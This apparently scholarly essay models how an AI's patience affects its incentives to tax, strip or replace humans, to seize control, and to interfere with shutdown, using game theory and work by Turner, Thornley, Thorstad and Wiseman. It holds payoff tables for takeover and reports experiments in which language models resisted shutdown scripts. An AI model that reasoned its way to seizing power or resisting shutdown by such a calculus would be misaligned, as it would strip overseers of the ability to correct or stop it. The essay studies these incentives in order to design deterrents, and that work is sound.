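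An autocratic AI might treat people somewhat better than this. Thompson suggests that it could commit to a fixed tax schedule, a cap on its share or due process before it took anything, so that people would produce more. But Olson's difficulty applies here too, because no independent power could enforce these limits. The AI would also be more tempted to break its promise if people trusted it and invested. Suppose their investment raises the tax the AI collects from 6 to 7 and the value of everything they own from 10 to 14. The AI then needs a δ of at least 0.58 to keep its word, up from 0.5. A very patient AI would still keep it, but people would need to know how patient the AI was before investing made sense.

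Some safety researchers propose building AI systems that care only about the near future, because such systems would have less reason to seek power or resist shutdown. Thompson uses the monopolist's case to argue that this could backfire, since a short-sighted AI would take everything people have, while a patient one would take a share over time. His warning applies to an AI that already rules, whereas the proposals are meant to keep an AI from gaining that power.

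### Does income fall after a grab?

The protection in Thompson's model comes from the gap between T and s. With S at 10 and T at 6, the threshold rises quickly as that gap closes.

| Income after stripping people (s) | Discount factor needed for taxing |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.80 |
| 5.5 | 0.89 |
| 6 or more | None below 1 is enough |

A medieval king would have lost much of his income without willing peasants, because it came from their harvests. Mines, power stations and data centres would also stop today without human workers. An AI that could run them itself would lose only the part of its income that depended on human effort. If it first had to buy machines to replace the workers, a patient AI would be more willing than an impatient one to pay for them.

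The loss must also last. Thompson assumes that one grab reduces income forever. If people recovered after one period of low income, the AI could grab every other period and collect 10, 2, 10, 2. That averages 6, the same as the tax, but the larger sums come first, so any AI with a δ below 1 would prefer it. If recovery took two periods, an AI would need a δ of at least 0.62 to prefer taxing. These thresholds match those for short punishments in the prisoner's dilemma, because the AI's only punishment is the income it loses while people recover. People who remembered the last grab might refuse to rebuild, which would make the loss last longer.

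### Is human output worth the land it uses?

Thompson argues that a superintelligence would still have a use for human work because of comparative advantage, the same reason a lawyer might hire an accountant who does the books more slowly than the lawyer could. Even if the AI could make zinc better than anyone, its processors might be worth more designing nanomachines or solving interstellar engineering problems. In that case, it would gain by leaving zinc to humans, and human work would remain a tax base.

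As in the case for trade, though, people's work must also be worth more to the AI than the resources they use. Suppose humans save the AI 4 units of computing a year by making its zinc, but use land and energy that would be worth 5 units a year to it. The AI would gain 1 unit a year by removing them. If the land and energy were worth only 3, it would gain the same amount by keeping them. Patience doesn't change which option is better, because the savings and the resource use both recur every year and δ scales them equally.

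Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, argues in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* that a superintelligence might not spare humans even if doing so took only a tiny share of its resources. He imagines one that surrounds the Sun with a shell to capture its light. Leaving a gap for the Earth would mean giving up about 4.5 parts in ten billion of that light. The same fraction of the businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is about $77, and Arnault does not give $77 to everyone who asks. Selling him a biscuit for $77 would require both that he value it at more than $77 and that he be unable to buy one for less elsewhere. Similarly, humans could trade work for sunlight only if the AI had no way to get the work done with fewer resources.

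But sparing humans would take so small a share of resources, 4.5 parts in ten billion, that even a slight liking or use for them would be enough to save them, as long as nothing else served the same purpose with fewer resources. Whether an AI would have such a liking depends on its goals, not on how high its δ is.

The value of human work could also change after the AI has taken control. The Victorian writer Samuel Butler thought machines might be kind to people because they would need people to survive. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) examines that idea in an evolutionary model where humans can restore AI systems after failures. If humans favour well-behaved systems when deciding which to restore, good behaviour improves an AI's chances of surviving a failure. But a sufficiently autonomous AI population can continue to grow while humans decline. The model addresses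 which systems survive and multiply, not what a far-sighted agent chooses, but the result is relevant to Thompson's tax base. An AI that needed people this century but expected not to need them in the next would have reason to spare them only until then, and a patient AI could plan for the change.

### Can people refuse to work?

In the last two of Thompson's cases, people's only protection is that they will produce less if the AI takes too much. Olson is sceptical that large populations can organise against a ruler, because each person bears the full burden of resisting and gets a tiny part of the benefit. But producing less needs less organisation than a revolt, because a farmer who expects to lose any surplus has no reason to grow one, whatever the neighbours do.

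But the AI could force people to work. Olson notes that hunting and gathering bands had little reason to keep slaves, because a captive produced too little beyond his own subsistence to justify the effort of guarding him. Farming raised that surplus, and slavery became common in farming societies. A superintelligence might need very few resources to watch millions of workers, which would make forced labour worthwhile even where the surplus was small. Thompson's *s* would then be close to T, or above it, since coerced people would go on producing after they had lost everything.

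Withholding effort would protect people only if they would do their work badly under coercion and the AI could not do it itself with fewer resources. Inventive or highly skilled work is hard to extract by force, but a superintelligence would excel at it. Routine labour may stay worth buying for longer, but it is easier to force because a guard can see whether someone is doing it.

### Rulers who want more than revenue

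Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006) questions the assumption that a settled ruler behaves like a profit-maximising business, citing Stalin and Mao as counterexamples. Both held power for decades, and millions of their subjects starved. Olson's theory can explain autocrats who tax heavily to pay for armies and prestige, and he mentions the Soviet Union as one case. It explains less well why a ruler would give up revenue to get rid of people he fears.

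An AI might have the same fear, since productive humans could sabotage it or build a rival. Suppose that people have a 5% chance each period of ending the AI's rule if it taxes them, after which it gets nothing, and that stripping them removes this risk. With the earlier payoffs, taxing is now worth 6/(1 − 0.95δ), which stays below 120 however patient the AI is. Stripping is worth 10 + 2δ/(1 − δ), which grows without limit as δ approaches 1. The AI taxes people if its δ is between about 0.54 and 0.97. A less patient AI strips them for the immediate gain, and a more patient one strips them to secure a long, undisturbed rule.

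## Seizure as an investment: when patience makes takeover pay

An AI that already rules may get rid of people because it is patient and wants a long, undisturbed reign. Similar reasoning could lead an AI to take power in the first place, since a takeover, like a dam, requires a large investment up front and then yields benefits for a long time.

### Three ranges of patience

The calculation below is an illustration and does not come from a published model. It adds seizure to the running example, in which an AI can already cooperate with humans or cheat them. Honest trade gives the AI c in every period. Seizure costs it K in the current period, when it also earns nothing from trade, and then brings it v per period on average. This average weighs the income after success and the income after failure by their chances. Seizure pays if

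δv/(1 − δ) − K > c/(1 − δ).

Multiplying by (1 − δ) and rearranging gives

δ > (c + K)/(v + K).

The threshold is below 1 only if v is greater than c. If seizure would bring the AI less per period than trade does, no amount of patience makes it worthwhile.

Suppose that trade yields the AI 3 per period, as before, and that seizure costs it 10. If seizure succeeds, the AI gets the whole 6 per period that the two sides used to share. If it fails, the AI gets nothing, perhaps because humans shut it down. With a 75% chance of success, v is 4.5 and the threshold for δ is 13/14.5, or about 0.90. The AI gives up 13 now (10 in costs and 3 in trade) for an expected gain of 1.5 in every later period. At a δ of 0.9, those gains are worth 13.5 today, slightly more than the 13 it gives up.

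| Discount factor | Value of cooperating | Value of cheating | Value of seizing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4.3 | 5.4 | −8.1 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 6 | −5.5 |
| 0.8 | 15 | 9 | 8 |
| 0.9 | 30 | 14 | 30.5 |
| 0.99 | 300 | 104 | 435.5 |

So the AI cheats if its δ is below 0.5, cooperates if δ is between 0.5 and about 0.90, and seizes control if δ is higher. Making an impatient system more patient would improve its behaviour until δ passed about 0.90, and then make it far worse. Its past conduct might not show whether it would seize control, because an AI with a δ of 0.8 and one with a δ of 0.99 would both trade honestly for as long as seizure was impossible.

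The chance of success matters as much as patience does. Success doubles the AI's income and failure ends that income, so a takeover attempt is worthwhile only if it is more likely to succeed than to fail.

| Chance of success | Average later income (v) | Discount factor above which seizure pays |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 2.7 | None below 1 |
| 55% | 3.3 | 0.98 |
| 65% | 3.9 | 0.94 |
| 75% | 4.5 | 0.90 |
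| 90% | 5.4 | 0.84 |
| 100% | 6 | 0.81 |

An agent with a δ of 0.8 would not attempt seizure even if it were certain to win, because it puts too much weight on the 13 it would lose today. If seizure were both certain and free, the threshold would fall to 3/6, or 0.5, and the cooperative range would disappear.

These figures are based on the AI's chance of success staying the same over time. If that chance were rising, a patient AI might trade for a while and seize control later. The figures are also based on the same δ for trading and seizing control, but an AI that expected humans to replace it if it kept trading would have less to lose by attacking.

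### Costs that patience shrinks

To an agent with discount factor δ, a single loss of K now is as bad as losing K(1 − δ) in every period from now on. The one-off loss of 10 is equivalent to a permanent loss of 5 per period at a δ of 0.5, of 1 at 0.9 and of 0.1 at 0.99. A loss that recurs every period doesn't shrink as δ rises.

This limits what a threat of damage can achieve. With a 75% chance of success, raising the damage from seizure from 10 to 100 moves the threshold from 0.90 to about 0.986, and raising it to 1,000 moves it to 0.9985. A sufficiently patient AI would still attack. But if its later income fell from 4.5 to 2.9 per period, it would do better to trade at any δ. Cutting the income from conquest by about a third therefore deters a very patient AI better than making the damage a hundred times as large.

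It can be hard to tell whether a safeguard would cause an AI a lasting or a temporary loss. Salib and Goldstein's "dead hand" would cripple chip production if humans were defeated. The loss would be lasting for an AI that could never rebuild the factories, but temporary for one that could rebuild them in five years, and a patient AI might accept a temporary loss.

Humans could also keep the peace by offering the AI a larger share of the 6. They would have to raise its share from 3 to about 3.8 if its δ is 0.95, and to about 4.4 if its δ is 0.99. The required share approaches 4.5 as δ approaches 1, so humans could always keep about a quarter of the total and still avoid the fight. The deal would have to last, because the AI gives up its chance of seizing control only in return for a higher income later.

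### When the prize grows

If both incomes grow by a fraction *g* each period, the condition becomes δ(1 + *g*) > (c + K)/(v + K). At 3% growth, the threshold for δ falls from 0.90 to 0.87, because the AI's losses from the fight come at the start while the income it wins keeps growing.

The two incomes may grow at different rates, and for a patient agent that difference can outweigh everything else. The AI with a 45% chance of success had no reason to attack at any δ, but if income under its sole control grew by 4% per period and income from trade by 3%, seizure would pay at any δ above about 0.93. With a 75% chance of success and the growth rates swapped, seizure pays only if δ is between about 0.90 and 0.93. A less patient AI finds the initial cost too high, and a more patient one prefers the faster growth that comes with trade.

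### Replacing the people one rules

The same formula applies to a ruler who can replace his subjects. Thompson's monopolist AI collected 6 per period in tax. Suppose it could spend 20 to build machines that would produce 8 per period from the same land and energy. Then c is 6, K is 20 and v is 8, so replacement pays if δ exceeds 26/28, or about 0.93. If Thompson's stripping option is still available on the earlier terms, an AI with δ below 0.5 takes everything people have, one with δ between 0.5 and 0.93 keeps taxing them, and one with δ above 0.93 replaces them.

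This restraint would weaken as machines became cheaper. If they cost 5, the threshold would fall to 0.85. If they still cost 20 but the AI could also take property worth 10 from the people it replaced, the threshold would be 0.89. People would be safe at every discount factor only if the machines produced no more than the 6 that the AI already collected from people.

### Moves that nobody can undo

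The folk theorem assumes that the same game recurs and that the injured party can still punish the other. A successful seizure violates both assumptions, so none of this contradicts the theorem.

Game theorists study changing situations with stochastic games, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. In these games, payoffs depend on a "state", such as a firm's stock of machinery, and the players' actions affect which state comes next. *A Folk Theorem for Stochastic Games* (Dutta, 1995) extended the folk theorem to a wide range of these games. *The Folk Theorem for Irreducible Stochastic Games with Imperfect Public Monitoring* (Fudenberg and Yamamoto, 2009) extended it further, to games where players see only imperfect signals of what others have done.

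Their result requires the game to be irreducible, meaning that no single player can permanently prevent the others from bringing about any given state. In one of their examples, a firm gains know-how when it makes a sale and gradually loses it otherwise. A firm that falls behind can catch up, so today's ranking has almost no effect on average profits over a very long future. Patient players can then reward and punish one another much as they would if the state never changed. In work from the same period, Horner, Sugaya and colleagues also assume that the starting state does not affect the average payoffs that very patient players can reach in equilibrium.

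Takeover breaks this condition. In the running example, the state might be "both sides active", "AI in control" or "AI destroyed". The last two are absorbing states, which the players never leave once they enter. Humans can average 3 per period if they start in the first state and nothing if they start in the second. Fudenberg and Yamamoto point out that any one-off game can be treated as the opening period of a stochastic game with an absorbing state. So even if the game continues forever, players may not be able to punish each other later.

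The option to seize control also raises the lowest average payoff to which humans can hold the AI, which was 1 in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma. If humans can't reduce the AI's 75% chance of success, it can secure an average of δv − K(1 − δ) by attacking, or about 4.4 at a δ of 0.99, so an equal split at 3 is no longer an equilibrium. Greater patience therefore removes cooperative equilibria here, whereas it only added them in the ordinary repeated game.

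A game with an absorbing state can still have a peaceful equilibrium. When its chance of success is 45%, the AI could make the irreversible move but has no reason to. If a game fails the folk theorem's condition, patience no longer guarantees that cooperation is possible, and whether it is possible depends on the payoffs.

### Firms that can bankrupt each other

*When Does Predation Dominate Collusion?* (Wiseman, 2016) works out a case of this kind for business rivals. Its one change to the usual model of repeated competition is that a firm that makes low profits for long enough may go bankrupt and never return. Any firm can start a price war and keep it going until it or all its rivals have failed. Firms with more money are more likely to survive, and each firm's financial strength rises and falls over time.

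Suppose two firms could share a monopoly's profits, but each has an 80% chance of winning a price war when it is at its strongest and the other is at its weakest. A very patient firm can wait for that moment and attack, which earns it nearly 80% of the monopoly profit on average. Either firm can do this, and no division of the profits gives both 80%, so the sharing must break down. Wiseman proves that if firms in such a market are patient enough and no new firms can enter, every Nash equilibrium has a price war that starts almost at once and lasts until at most one firm is left.

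Wiseman cites the steamboat trade between New Jersey and Manhattan in the 1820s. Cornelius Vanderbilt's Union Line cut its fare to zero and added a free dinner, until the poorer Exchange Line collapsed. Wiseman quotes Renehan, who describes the losses as "an investment in future prices". Southern Bell Telephone lost heavily for five years in Richmond, Virginia, and then bought its competitor in 1903 for a third of the original asking price.

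Wiseman finds that patience has the same two effects on firms as in the seizure example. Patient firms are less willing to give up future shared profits for a quick gain from undercutting, but more willing to accept temporary losses for a lasting monopoly. He constructs one case where raising δ makes collusion possible and another where it makes collusion impossible. He also finds that growing demand has much the same effect as greater patience, because it makes today's losses small compared with later profits.

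His exceptions show what it would take for patient rivals to live together. In one, two shops stand at opposite ends of a street, and each serves the customers nearest to it. A shop that ruined its rival would earn no more than before, because the other shop's customers live too far away. An AI would be in that position if it could not use what humans have. In the other, the loser cannot be driven out. American courts in the 1880s relieved bankrupt railroads of most of their fixed costs and told them to cut prices, so a bankrupt railroad remained a dangerous competitor.

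The firms in Wiseman's model are equally patient, but humans and AI systems might not be. Coloma's *An Integrated Model of Predation and Collusion* studies two firms with different discount factors and finds predation when one is patient and the other is not. If both are patient, the game has several equilibria and may become a war of attrition. On that model, a patient AI would be more dangerous to a government that could not plan beyond the next election than to one that could.

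These models assume that firms care only about profit, and price wars among real companies often end without a bankruptcy. The results are still useful for the AI case because they come from a structure that AI takeover shares, a temporary loss followed by the permanent removal of a rival.

### Do most goals make control worth having?

The seizure formula takes v as given. Several related theorems concern whether AI agents with very different goals would all benefit from staying switched on and gaining power.

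In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019), Turner, Smith and colleagues consider an agent that moves among a finite number of states, each of which gives it a reward, and that always follows the best possible plan. They define the power of a state *s* as how well the agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

power(*s*) = (1 − δ)/δ × average of [V(*s*) − R(*s*)].

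R(*s*) is the reward for being in the state now, and V(*s*) is the total discounted reward from the best plan that starts there. Subtracting R(*s*) leaves only future reward, and the factor in front converts the total into an average per period. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, a dead end has a power of 1/2. A state from which the agent can settle permanently in either of two places has a power of 2/3, because the larger of two such numbers averages 2/3.

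In a simple example, patience makes an agent less likely to prefer being shut down. Suppose an agent can either shut down or enter a corridor that leads to nine rooms, and it can stay in any room forever. We don't know its goals, so we treat each of these places, including being off, as equally likely to be its favorite. An agent that cares only about its next step compares being off with being in the corridor, so the chance that it prefers being off is one in two. An agent that cares about its long-run average reward compares being off with the best of the nine rooms, so the chance falls to one in ten.

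Turner and colleagues prove results of this form for a broad class of environments. For most ways of assigning rewards to states, an agent that maximises its long-run average reward does better by avoiding shutdown. In their Pac-Man example, being eaten leads to a single final screen, while survival leaves thousands of possibilities. Some of their other results hold at every discount factor, but only in environments with stricter symmetries. They conjecture that agents with a δ close to 1 would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents.

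According to *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), short-sighted agents might tend to gather power that is useful immediately, and far-sighted agents power that is useful in the long run. An agent that doesn't discount future rewards at all loses nothing by waiting, so if it can stay where it is, staying preserves its power at least as well as any other action. An extremely patient agent might therefore appear inactive for a long time.

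The theorems apply to perfect planners that see everything relevant in a finite world. Turner and colleagues expect the main conclusions to extend to less idealised agents, but they acknowledge that they do not formally understand when power-seeking would disempower others. The theorems also compare survival with shutdown, whereas the seizure example compares conquest with trade. An AI that trades with humans is already switched on and has many options, so the theorems don't show that it would do better by conquest.

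The philosopher David Thorstad objects to the step from "power would be useful" to "the agent will seize it". In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he writes that money would serve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. He thinks that anyone predicting a catastrophe must show that AI systems would care so little about the consequences that they would permanently disempower humanity, and that neither the theorems nor the usual informal arguments show this.

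If an AI had such scruples, their form would matter. If it disliked the act of seizing control as much as a one-time loss of 20 units, K would rise from 10 to 30 and the threshold from 0.90 to about 0.96, so a very patient AI would still attack. If it instead disliked each period in which humans remained powerless as much as a loss of 2 units, success would be worth only 4 per period. With a 75% chance of success, v would fall to 3, which is no more than trade yields, so seizure would never be worthwhile. So an AI trained to find betrayal distasteful may be less safe than one that cares how people fare afterwards.

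### Patience and the off switch

Avoiding shutdown is a smaller version of seizure, since it takes away one of the main ways humans can punish or correct an AI. The philosopher Elliott Thornley (2024) studied an agent that can leave a shutdown button alone or make someone more or less likely to press it. According to *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal analysis of how people can halt AI agents, his three theorems show that agents meeting some seemingly modest conditions will often try to influence the button, even when they must give something up to do so. Patience helps make an agent useful, but it can also strengthen the agent's incentive to influence the button.

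In the running example, an AI that earns 3 per period expects a 50% chance that humans will press the button at the end of this period, and interfering would cut that chance to 10%. The AI would give up as much as 0.4 × 3δ/(1 − δ) to interfere. That limit is 1.2 when δ is 0.5, 10.8 when δ is 0.9 and about 119 when δ is 0.99. Thornley's reasoning also implies that an agent that expected its future to be worse than being off would try to get the button pressed.

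In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), Thorstad lists the six assumptions behind Thornley's first theorem, which says that an agent meeting them will interfere with the shutdown button whenever it prefers what would follow if the button were pressed to what would follow if it weren't, or the reverse. The agent's preferences must be consistent in three ways: they don't depend on which other options are available, they aren't circular, and they favour a higher chance of a better result. The agent must be indifferent to shifts of probability between two equally good results. It must plan by working backwards from its own predicted later choices. It must also be indifferent to interfering with the button, apart from the effects of doing so.

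Thorstad disputes that the theorem is relevant when someone has asked the agent to stop. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. An AI could likewise prefer to keep running and still prefer to obey a request to shut down. An agent that cares about human wishes would violate the theorem's last assumption, because it cares whether it is defying an order. An urgent request to stop also gives the AI reason to suspect that carrying on would be disastrous.

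This is a good reply if the AI cares about people or about what they know, but it does not help if the AI is indifferent to them, like the one in the seizure example. Thorstad accepts that such indifference would weaken his objection, but says that anyone who assumes indifference must argue for it.

Experiments give some support to both sides. As Thorstad recounts, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that the next request would trigger a shutdown script. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs. When a prompt told them to allow the shutdown, the rate dropped to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how to comply. These systems clearly respond to instructions rather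 than treating them as irrelevant. But the experiments did not vary how patient the models were, and the models had little to gain by staying on beyond finishing some maths problems.

Another theorem, by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar (2023), connects patience, or low discounting, with avoiding shutdown. They consider an agent in a situation unlike any in its training. It can shut down or move to other states, including one it can always return to. If the agent's learned goals make shutdown the best choice, swapping the rewards of the shutdown state and the returnable state produces goals that make a sufficiently patient agent stay on. The agent must be patient because it may have to pass through many unrewarding states to reach the returnable one. More returnable states allow more such swaps, so if all goals that fit the training are equally likely, an agent with many returnable states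 will probably resist shutdown.

Thorstad rejects the assumption that all goals consistent with an agent's training are equally likely. An agent that has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes will probably not steal an albino snake, even if it has never seen one. Trained systems apply what they learned to new situations, though imperfectly, so the theorem is weak evidence about what current AI systems would do. It does show that when training leaves an agent's goals largely undetermined, patience makes the agent more likely to avoid shutdown.

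One proposed solution is to keep an agent patient without giving it a reason to prolong its own survival. Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026), building on Thornley's work, train simple agents to have no preference between runs of different lengths. For any given length, the agent collects as many coins as it can, but it chooses at random between a short run and a long one, so it can plan far ahead within a run without giving anything up to extend it. Thorstad objects that this wastes opportunities. Even if three more moves would let the agent collect a thousand more coins, it would still choose the short run half the time.

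### Would anyone else punish a takeover?

So far we have assumed that a successful seizure ends all punishment. But other AI systems, or countries beyond its reach, might still punish the AI by attacking it or refusing to deal with it.

In the running example, suppose that outsiders have a 0.5% chance in each period of overthrowing an AI that has seized power and leaving it with nothing, while trade carries no such risk. Seizure is then better for the AI than trade only if δ is between about 0.91 and 0.99. If the chance is 2%, seizure is not better at any δ. A persistent threat works well against very patient agents because it lowers the value of every future period. A single retaliatory strike deters them much less. A strike that was certain to take 50 from the AI, on top of the original loss of 10, would raise the threshold for seizure only to about 0.98.

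Wiseman shows how group punishment can work even when players can destroy one another. In his model, when new firms can enter the market at a small cost, a large enough group of patient firms can share the monopoly profit indefinitely by threatening a joint price war against any member that cheats and any newcomer. A firm that fought its way to a monopoly would attract challengers, who would have little chance against a united group. By analogy, AI systems might restrain one another if each expected new rivals to keep appearing. But the same threat keeps newcomers out of the market, so a group of AIs could be at peace with one another and still exclude humans.

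Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares doubt that humans would benefit from any such arrangement. In *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they imagine a young AI that humans can still shut down. It offers to spend a large share of the universe's resources on a wonderful future for humanity if humans let it grow into a superintelligence. They think humans should refuse, because the AI probably won't value promises for their own sake, and once it is superintelligent, humans will have no way to punish it for breaking one.

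Greater patience would not help here, because a patient AI has more reason than an impatient one to break a promise that it would otherwise have to honour forever. If keeping the promise lowers the AI's payoff by 1 per period and brings it nothing in return, the total discounted loss is 10 at a δ of 0.9 and 100 at 0.99.

They also consider an AI that badly needs a deal because a reckless developer is two months from building a rival that would destroy both the AI and humanity. Even if this AI could bind its future self, humans couldn't tell a real commitment from a lie or an honest mistake. Humans are like used-car buyers who can't tell a working car from a broken one, and whose willingness to pay attracts dishonest sellers.

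Two superintelligences might be able to trust each other by examining each other's workings. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, wrote a program, FairBot, that reads its opponent's code and cooperates if it can prove that the opponent will cooperate. Two FairBots cooperate even in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. Humans cannot check an AI this way, because they would have to predict how it would reason once it became far more intelligent.

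This ability to inspect one another weakens an argument for third-party punishment. Barnett argued from precedent that an AI would hesitate to rob humans because other AIs might later treat it the same way. A bad reputation would also make partners wary. But if AIs can check directly whether another AI will keep its promises to them, they learn little of use from how it treats humans. Reputation matters more among AIs that cannot inspect one another, although they would also find it harder to trust each other to join in a punishment.

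Powers have sometimes broken their word even when others could see them do it. *AIs Won’t Keep Their Promises* cites European colonists who drove Native Americans from land guaranteed to them by treaty, once the tribes could no longer resist. Any damage to the colonists' reputation was evidently too small to stop them. Some Europeans did mostly keep their agreements, and Yudkowsky and Soares attribute such behaviour partly to a sense of honour that an AI would probably lack.

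The conclusion that a superintelligence would have no practical reason to keep its word holds if no one is left who could punish it. An AI that had seized a single country would still face foreign armies and embargoes, and might depend on imported chips. It could have good reason to treat its captives well if foreign powers cared about them and were prepared to keep up the pressure for years.

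## Why a longer future can make rivals fight: arms costs and shifting power

In Salib and Goldstein's example, a war between humans and AI would destroy a fifth of all resources, so a peaceful split could leave both better off. Economists and political scientists have long asked why human rivals so often fail to reach such a deal. In several of their models, the rivals fight because they care about the future.

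### Why war needs explaining

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) argues that a leader's expected gain from a war doesn't explain the war, because both sides would do better to reach the same result without the losses of fighting. The lack of a world government to stop states from fighting doesn't explain it either, since that makes war possible but not worthwhile. An explanation has to show what keeps the two sides from finding a deal that both prefer. In the simplest such deal, described in a 1985 passage that Baliga and Sjostrom quote in their survey of the field, the expected loser pays the expected winner and nobody fights.

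In the bargaining model of war, two sides contest a prize worth 1. Side A would win a war with probability *p*, and the war would destroy a fraction *d* of the prize. A therefore expects *p*(1 − *d*) from fighting, and B expects (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*). These add up to 1 − *d*, so peace leaves *d* more to share than war does. If A has a 70% chance of winning and war destroys a fifth of the prize, A expects 0.56 and B expects 0.24. Both prefer peace if A gets between 0.56 and 0.76.

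Fearon finds two convincing reasons why such a deal might fail. One is that the sides have different information about their strength or resolve, and each has reason to bluff. Suppose war would destroy a fifth of the prize, and an AI thinks it has a 60% chance of winning while humans put its chance at 30%. The AI will hold out for 0.48 of the prize and humans for 0.56, which add up to more than the whole. With this much destruction, no deal is possible if the AI's estimate of its chances exceeds the humans' estimate by more than 25 percentage points.

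The other reason is a commitment problem, in which both sides prefer a deal to a fight but at least one of them cannot be trusted to keep the deal later. Fearon also considers whether rivals fight because some prizes, such as a throne, cannot be divided, but finds this explanation less persuasive. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that these disputes are commitment problems too. Two claimants could draw lots for the throne, with the same odds as a war and none of the damage. They fight instead because the loser of the draw might refuse to accept the result.

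Rivals who care only about the present can still go to war because they disagree about who is stronger. Commitment problems depend on what each side expects to happen later, so they can get worse as rivals care more about the future.

### The cost of staying armed

Rivals who don't trust each other usually keep weapons even in peacetime, and those weapons cost money. Suppose two evenly matched rivals contest a prize of 1 per period, and each spends 0.15 per period on arms. If they settle, each gets half the prize minus the cost of its arms, or 0.35 per period. If they fight, the war destroys 0.2 of that period's prize. The winner takes the remaining 0.8, keeps the whole prize in later periods and no longer needs arms. In the period of the war, each side's expected payoff is 0.25, which is a half chance of winning 0.8, or 0.4, minus the 0.15 spent on arms.

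If there is only one period, both sides prefer to settle. If there are two, a war in the first saves them 0.3 (2 × 0.15) in arms in the second. War is then better for both when 0.3δ is greater than 0.2, which means δ above about 0.67. In a model where both sides are fully informed, Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2000) found that rivals who would settle in a one-period contest may fight in a two-period one.

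If the contest has no end, the saving recurs in every later period, and the threshold falls to 0.4.

| Discount factor | Each side's value from armed peace | Each side's value from war |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| 0.4 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| 0.9 | 3.5 | 4.75 |
| 0.99 | 35 | 49.75 |

As with the cost of seizure, patience makes one-time damage from war matter less, but not lasting damage. If the war reduced the prize by 0.2 in every period, the threshold in the endless contest would be 0.67. If the reduction were more than 0.3, armed peace would be better at any δ.

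*Can the shadow of the future harm cooperation?* (Skaperdas and Syropoulos, 1996) had already challenged the usual view that valuing the future helps cooperation. In its model of conflict over time, waste increases with the value rivals place on the future, the growth rate of their resources, their initial resources and the effectiveness of conflict. McBride and Skaperdas later found laboratory support for the prediction that open conflict becomes more likely as the future matters more.

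Powell reaches a similar result with a model in which two states divide their income between arms and consumption. If they are very patient, at least one prefers war whenever war would destroy a smaller share of resources than the two spend on deterring each other. He quotes a 1953 letter from President Eisenhower to his secretary of state. Eisenhower thought the United States could deter a nuclear-armed Soviet Union, but he feared that bearing the cost indefinitely would drive the country either to war or into some kind of dictatorship. The United States did bear that cost for decades without attacking, so this motive does not always lead to war. A nuclear war would also have done far more lasting damage than the wars in these examples.

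Humans who distrust an AI would similarly have to keep spending money on monitoring it, isolating its servers and limiting what it may do. The AI might spend its own resources on hiding from them. If the humans' spending were large and permanent, a patient government could prefer to destroy the AI and end the expense, even if it was confident of containing it. Cheaper monitoring would reduce this motive.

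### Why the rivals cannot buy their way out

At a δ of 0.9, armed peace is worth 3.5 to each rival, or 7 in total, and war is worth 9.5 in total. A side payment from one rival to the other can't close this gap, because it would come out of the same 7 and at least one of them would still expect more from fighting. If neither side armed, they would have 10 to share, and both would prefer that to war. To get the extra 3, they need an agreement about the weapons.

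McBride and Skaperdas (2005), in *Explaining Conflict in Low-Income Countries*, attribute such wars to the lack of anyone who can enforce a long-term contract on arms. They also argue that war changes the rivals' future positions in a way that peace does not. Even short-term deals can then break down, though they would spare both sides the losses of fighting.

By analogy with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, patient rivals might enforce disarmament themselves by threatening to rearm if anyone cheats. But a rival that arms in secret may win before the other can respond. Suppose a secretly armed side takes the whole prize without a fight unless inspectors catch it in time. If they do, the other side rearms and the two fight at even odds. At a δ of 0.5, inspectors must catch at least 77% of such attempts to deter both sides from cheating. That minimum rises to 95% at a δ of 0.9 and 99.5% at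 0.99.

Patience makes weak monitoring more dangerous here, because a side that breaches successfully gets the whole prize from then on. In the ordinary repeated game it has the opposite effect, because even a small chance of losing a long and profitable relationship is a serious penalty. If inspectors caught every attempted breach in time, disarmament would hold at any discount factor δ.

### Trade and the value of the prize

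*Trade Openness and the Settlement of Domestic Disputes in the Shadow* (Garfinkel and Syropoulos, 2015) finds that trade can make war more attractive. In its model, two groups in a small country contest land that yields oil. Each group has labour that can make either butter or guns, and the country sells its surplus abroad at world prices. A group's chance of winning a war equals its share of all the guns. War destroys some of the current period's output, but the winner then keeps the land for good without needing more guns.

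A higher oil price makes the land more valuable, so both groups make more guns. More patient groups also make more guns if they expect to fight, because the winner keeps the land forever. Patience makes no difference when the groups expect to settle, because they will have to negotiate again next period anyway.

Suppose that each group's labour is worth 1 per period and that war destroys a fifth of the current period's output. The model's formulas then give these thresholds:

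| Oil income from the contested land, per period | Discount factor above which both groups do better with war |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.37 |
| 20 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 0.91 |

At first, more valuable oil makes war more attractive, because the groups put more labour into guns during an armed peace. Once all their labour goes into guns, they can't arm any further, but the oil that a war would destroy keeps becoming more valuable, so at very high prices peace becomes attractive again. Garfinkel and Syropoulos likewise find that settlement is most likely to last when the gains from trade are largest.

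These thresholds are not enough to ensure peace. Even when both groups would be better off settling, one might gain by arming more heavily and attacking. War is also always an equilibrium, because a group that expects an attack has no reason to hold back. But the model assumes that victory is permanent. Garfinkel and Syropoulos acknowledge that if the loser could recover and fight again, the winner would have to keep arming, which could remove the advantage of war.

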